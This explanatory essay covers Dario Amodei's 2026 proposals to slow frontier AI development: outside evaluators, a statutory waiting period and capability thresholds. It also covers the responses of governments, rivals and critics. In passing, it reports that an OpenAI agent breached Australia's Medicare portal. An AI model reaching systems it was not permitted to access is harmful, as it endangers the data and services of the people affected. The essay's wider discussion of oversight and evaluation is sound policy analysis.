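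Amodei also feels the harm of delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people will die because of the slowdown he wants, which is Andreessen's complaint against decelerationists. He accepts that harm because he thinks building AI too fast would be reckless.

### The three steps

Axios compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if they slowed down together, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. To escape, each lab has to be able to see that its rivals are keeping their promises, so Amodei's plan starts with inspection:

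1. Outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside each frontier company with ongoing access like an employee's. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

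The steps can overlap, and companies would keep training models throughout. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants labs to use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, test more, and work on alignment and interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. It is the only step a company can take alone, but it does not by itself slow AI development, because an evaluator may confirm that a lab is going as fast as it can.

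### Support from rivals, refusal from governments

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's statement did not commit him to anything.

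Altman and Amodei also want time for somewhat different purposes. Altman had spoken of letting society strengthen its defences, while Amodei mainly wants to advance alignment research. Thousands of hospitals and power companies could take much longer to secure their systems than a few laboratories take to improve their methods. They might therefore agree to slow down and later disagree about when to speed up again.

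President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, who wanted America to move as fast as it could, also opposed one. On 29 September Trump offered the companies a voluntary agreement instead, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

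The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal safeguards against dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking
- a team that checks whether those safeguards work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to oversee the process

The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, but none of the four layers restricts how fast a company may advance. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Its text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated the work as finished.

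China's response was hostile too. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reported. The charge has some basis. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while asking its government to cooperate on safety. The chip controls could help negotiations if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for limits that inspectors could check. But Amodei wants to keep the controls, which leaves China with less to gain from an agreement.

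France tried to bring democracies together without Washington. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared warnings could still be useful, because the Australian government waited months to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. But the Paris Call does not pace AI development, and the government with authority over most of the leading labs did not sign it.

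### A speed limit in law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and asked for laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
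2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
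5. Regulators would block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no figures.

The last principle turns an if-then commitment into law. A company could no longer drop the rule when its competitors moved ahead, which was one of the two problems that wrecked Anthropic's original promise to pause. The law would not fix the other problem, which is that the tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

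Amodei also answers several accelerationist arguments. He thinks nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In a direct reply to Sacks, he wants to keep existing liability law but does not think it is enough on its own. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this plan voluntarily, though Amodei describes its measures as experiments and not permanent commitments.

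| Part of the plan | Done by early December 2026 | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted some | Full access like an employee's, at every frontier lab |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic waits 14 days | 60 to 90 days for all frontier labs |
| Slower training | Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January | A longer delay if safety work falls short |
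| Releases | Anthropic is holding back some frontier models | General release once it can detect misuse better |
| Staff | Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security | More than 100 others will follow |
| Limits shared by companies | None | Capability thresholds set by an agency |
| Agreement with China | Washington has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents | Limits that each side can verify |

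Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first stage of building a model, but continuing smaller-scale research. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

### How much would the wait slow things down?

A 90-day wait would set a lab back by much less than 90 days, because its staff could keep working with the previous model. Suppose that model makes research twice as fast as people working alone, and the new one would make it three times as fast. During the wait, the lab would do 180 days' worth of unaided research instead of 270. It could do the missing 90 days' worth in 30 days with the new model, so the wait would put it 30 days behind. Anthropic's 14-day wait would put it less than five days behind.

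The rule matters more when AI improves in larger jumps. If the new model made research 20 times as fast, a 90-day wait would put the lab 81 days behind. Amodei's speed limit would therefore slow gradual progress only a little but greatly slow a sudden explosion, which seems to be his intention.

But it would still allow very fast progress. With a 90-day wait, a lab could go through about four generations a year, and if each one doubled the pace of research, the pace would rise 16-fold in a year. Training also takes time, and regulators could lengthen the wait, so the real figure might be much lower. Still, the calculation supports Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, who says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

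For a similar reason, the six-week delay is modest compared with the acceleration that alarmed Amodei. If Anthropic now advances twice as fast as it used to and stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so he is giving up part of a narrow lead.

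### Is it a ploy?

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Sacks argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he really believes frontier AI could end humanity. Amodei answers that Anthropic attracts researchers and customers by behaving responsibly, which pushes competitors to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them.

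This may well improve behaviour at other companies, and OpenAI copied the promise to let evaluators in. But Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in his commentary on Part 2 that Anthropic is therefore causing two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. Whether this does more good than harm depends on which race moves faster, and Amodei's call for a slowdown suggests that safety has been falling behind.

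Other critics think Anthropic wants rules that hold its rivals back. Zuckerberg told labs to police themselves without a cartel, and the investor Ed Dowd complained about common standards that open-source competitors would have to meet. Amodei's law would exempt small startups, but a company trying to reach the frontier would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

The delay itself is weak evidence of sacrifice. In late October, a month before the essay, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a frontier model to strengthen protection against theft. Preventing theft of a model's weights is part of safety, because a thief could remove the safeguards. But it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

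Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants from the government. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the second essay but says the company has supported only one federal bill. That draft, from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. The essay calls for nearly the opposite on both points. Amodei publicly fought an earlier attempt to override state laws and now promises to make legislation one of his top priorities. Someone could reasonably believe him and still judge the company by the bills it pays lobbyists to support.

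### Is it too weak?

Supporters of a ban think Amodei doesn't go far enough. Bernie Sanders compared the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff, who must brake, not just ease off the accelerator, Common Dreams reported. His ally Greg Casar responded to the second essay by promoting their bill to outlaw superintelligence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object more to the mechanism than to the speed. They argue that regulators can't judge models case by case because nobody knows how to reliably measure a model's future dangers, and that companies might then carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

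Their objection is serious, but it applies most to the capability thresholds, which depend on conclusive test results. A fixed waiting period starts when training ends, so it works even if every test is inconclusive. If Westover and Sheffield are right, legislators should rely more on waiting periods and make them longer.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country paused together, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to notice in time, a question made more pressing because Hubinger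 admits the company lacks a plan for superintelligence.

### Who should hold the brake?

Coxon argued that private companies should not make this decision alone. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and his second essay proposes giving regulators power over training as well as sales. But giving officials the final decision raises the problem of whether they can be trusted with it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the people who would control it.

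The sudden June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline shows why this matters. A law could require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal, which would make abuse harder but also slow urgent decisions. Le Pogam also warned that only large laboratories can afford the lawyers to shape such rules. Embedded evaluators would help if they reported to the public as well as the regulator, because outsiders could then judge both the company and the officials.

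### The antitrust problem

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, and a promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could look like such an agreement. Good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that the society could not justify its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous.

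Agreements between competitors to slow technology down are legally suspect for good reason. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. Such agreements can protect the public from a hazard, but companies can also use them to avoid the expense of removing one.

Amodei's second essay avoids much of the antitrust risk. If Congress orders every frontier lab to wait 90 days, the labs don't need to agree on anything with each other, and companies may lawfully lobby together for such a law. Congress could also grant a narrow antitrust exemption for safety agreements. OpenAI's rival proposal, which Altman and Brockman published hours after Amodei's essay, carries more antitrust risk. According to Diario TI, it relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role.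 Competitors can usually share safety methods without much legal risk, but agreeing on when to train or release their products is riskier.

### Can evaluators verify it?

A large training run needs thousands of chips and many staff, so a company could hardly hide one from evaluators who really had an employee's access. Evaluators would find the waiting period harder to enforce, because safety work is exempt and the same research can make a model both safer and more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, began largely as alignment research and helped turn language models into commercial products. A lab could honestly describe a project as safety work and still use it to build a better successor.

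Mowshowitz says the promise of access has not fully held up in practice, because even well-meaning labs have trade secrets to protect. In METR's study of Anthropic, the evaluators saw the evidence Anthropic withheld from the published report. Their access is what matters for checking compliance, but rivals and the public have to trust the evaluators' account.

Evaluators also lack the legal powers that bank supervisors have. METR works inside a company only with that company's permission. Even legal powers aren't always enough. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but did not force the bank to fix them quickly enough. Under Amodei's plan, an evaluator who found a violation would need a regulator willing to act on it.

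### Rivals and shareholders

The companies kept releasing models while their leaders discussed pacing. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Anthropic followed with two more powerful models on 9 November, and Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic. Her defence is fair, because labs had probably trained many of these models before the essay, and pacing is meant to allow releases. For the same reasons, outsiders can't tell from the release schedule whether anyone has slowed down.

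Chinese labs pose a different problem because no American waiting period applies to them, and they have released new flagship models for anyone to download almost every month this year. Amodei estimates that American labs are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead. If he is right, a single one-month delay would leave most of that lead intact, but a month's delay with every generation could use it up within a few years. Chip controls might slow Chinese labs enough to prevent that. The delays would also reduce the lead less if Chinese companies depend on copying American labs.

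Shareholders add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, and its prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping series of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. As a public benefit corporation, it may legally weigh its mission against profit, but investors who dislike the result can sell. Yet the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though a newly listed share can rise for many reasons. The delay was also only six weeks and left revenue untouched, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

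Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reported that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. They also expect a return, so staying private doesn't remove the reason to race, though it may spare Altman from quarterly results.

To find out whether Anthropic would accept a binding limit, Bullock has suggested that somebody write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January could write it.
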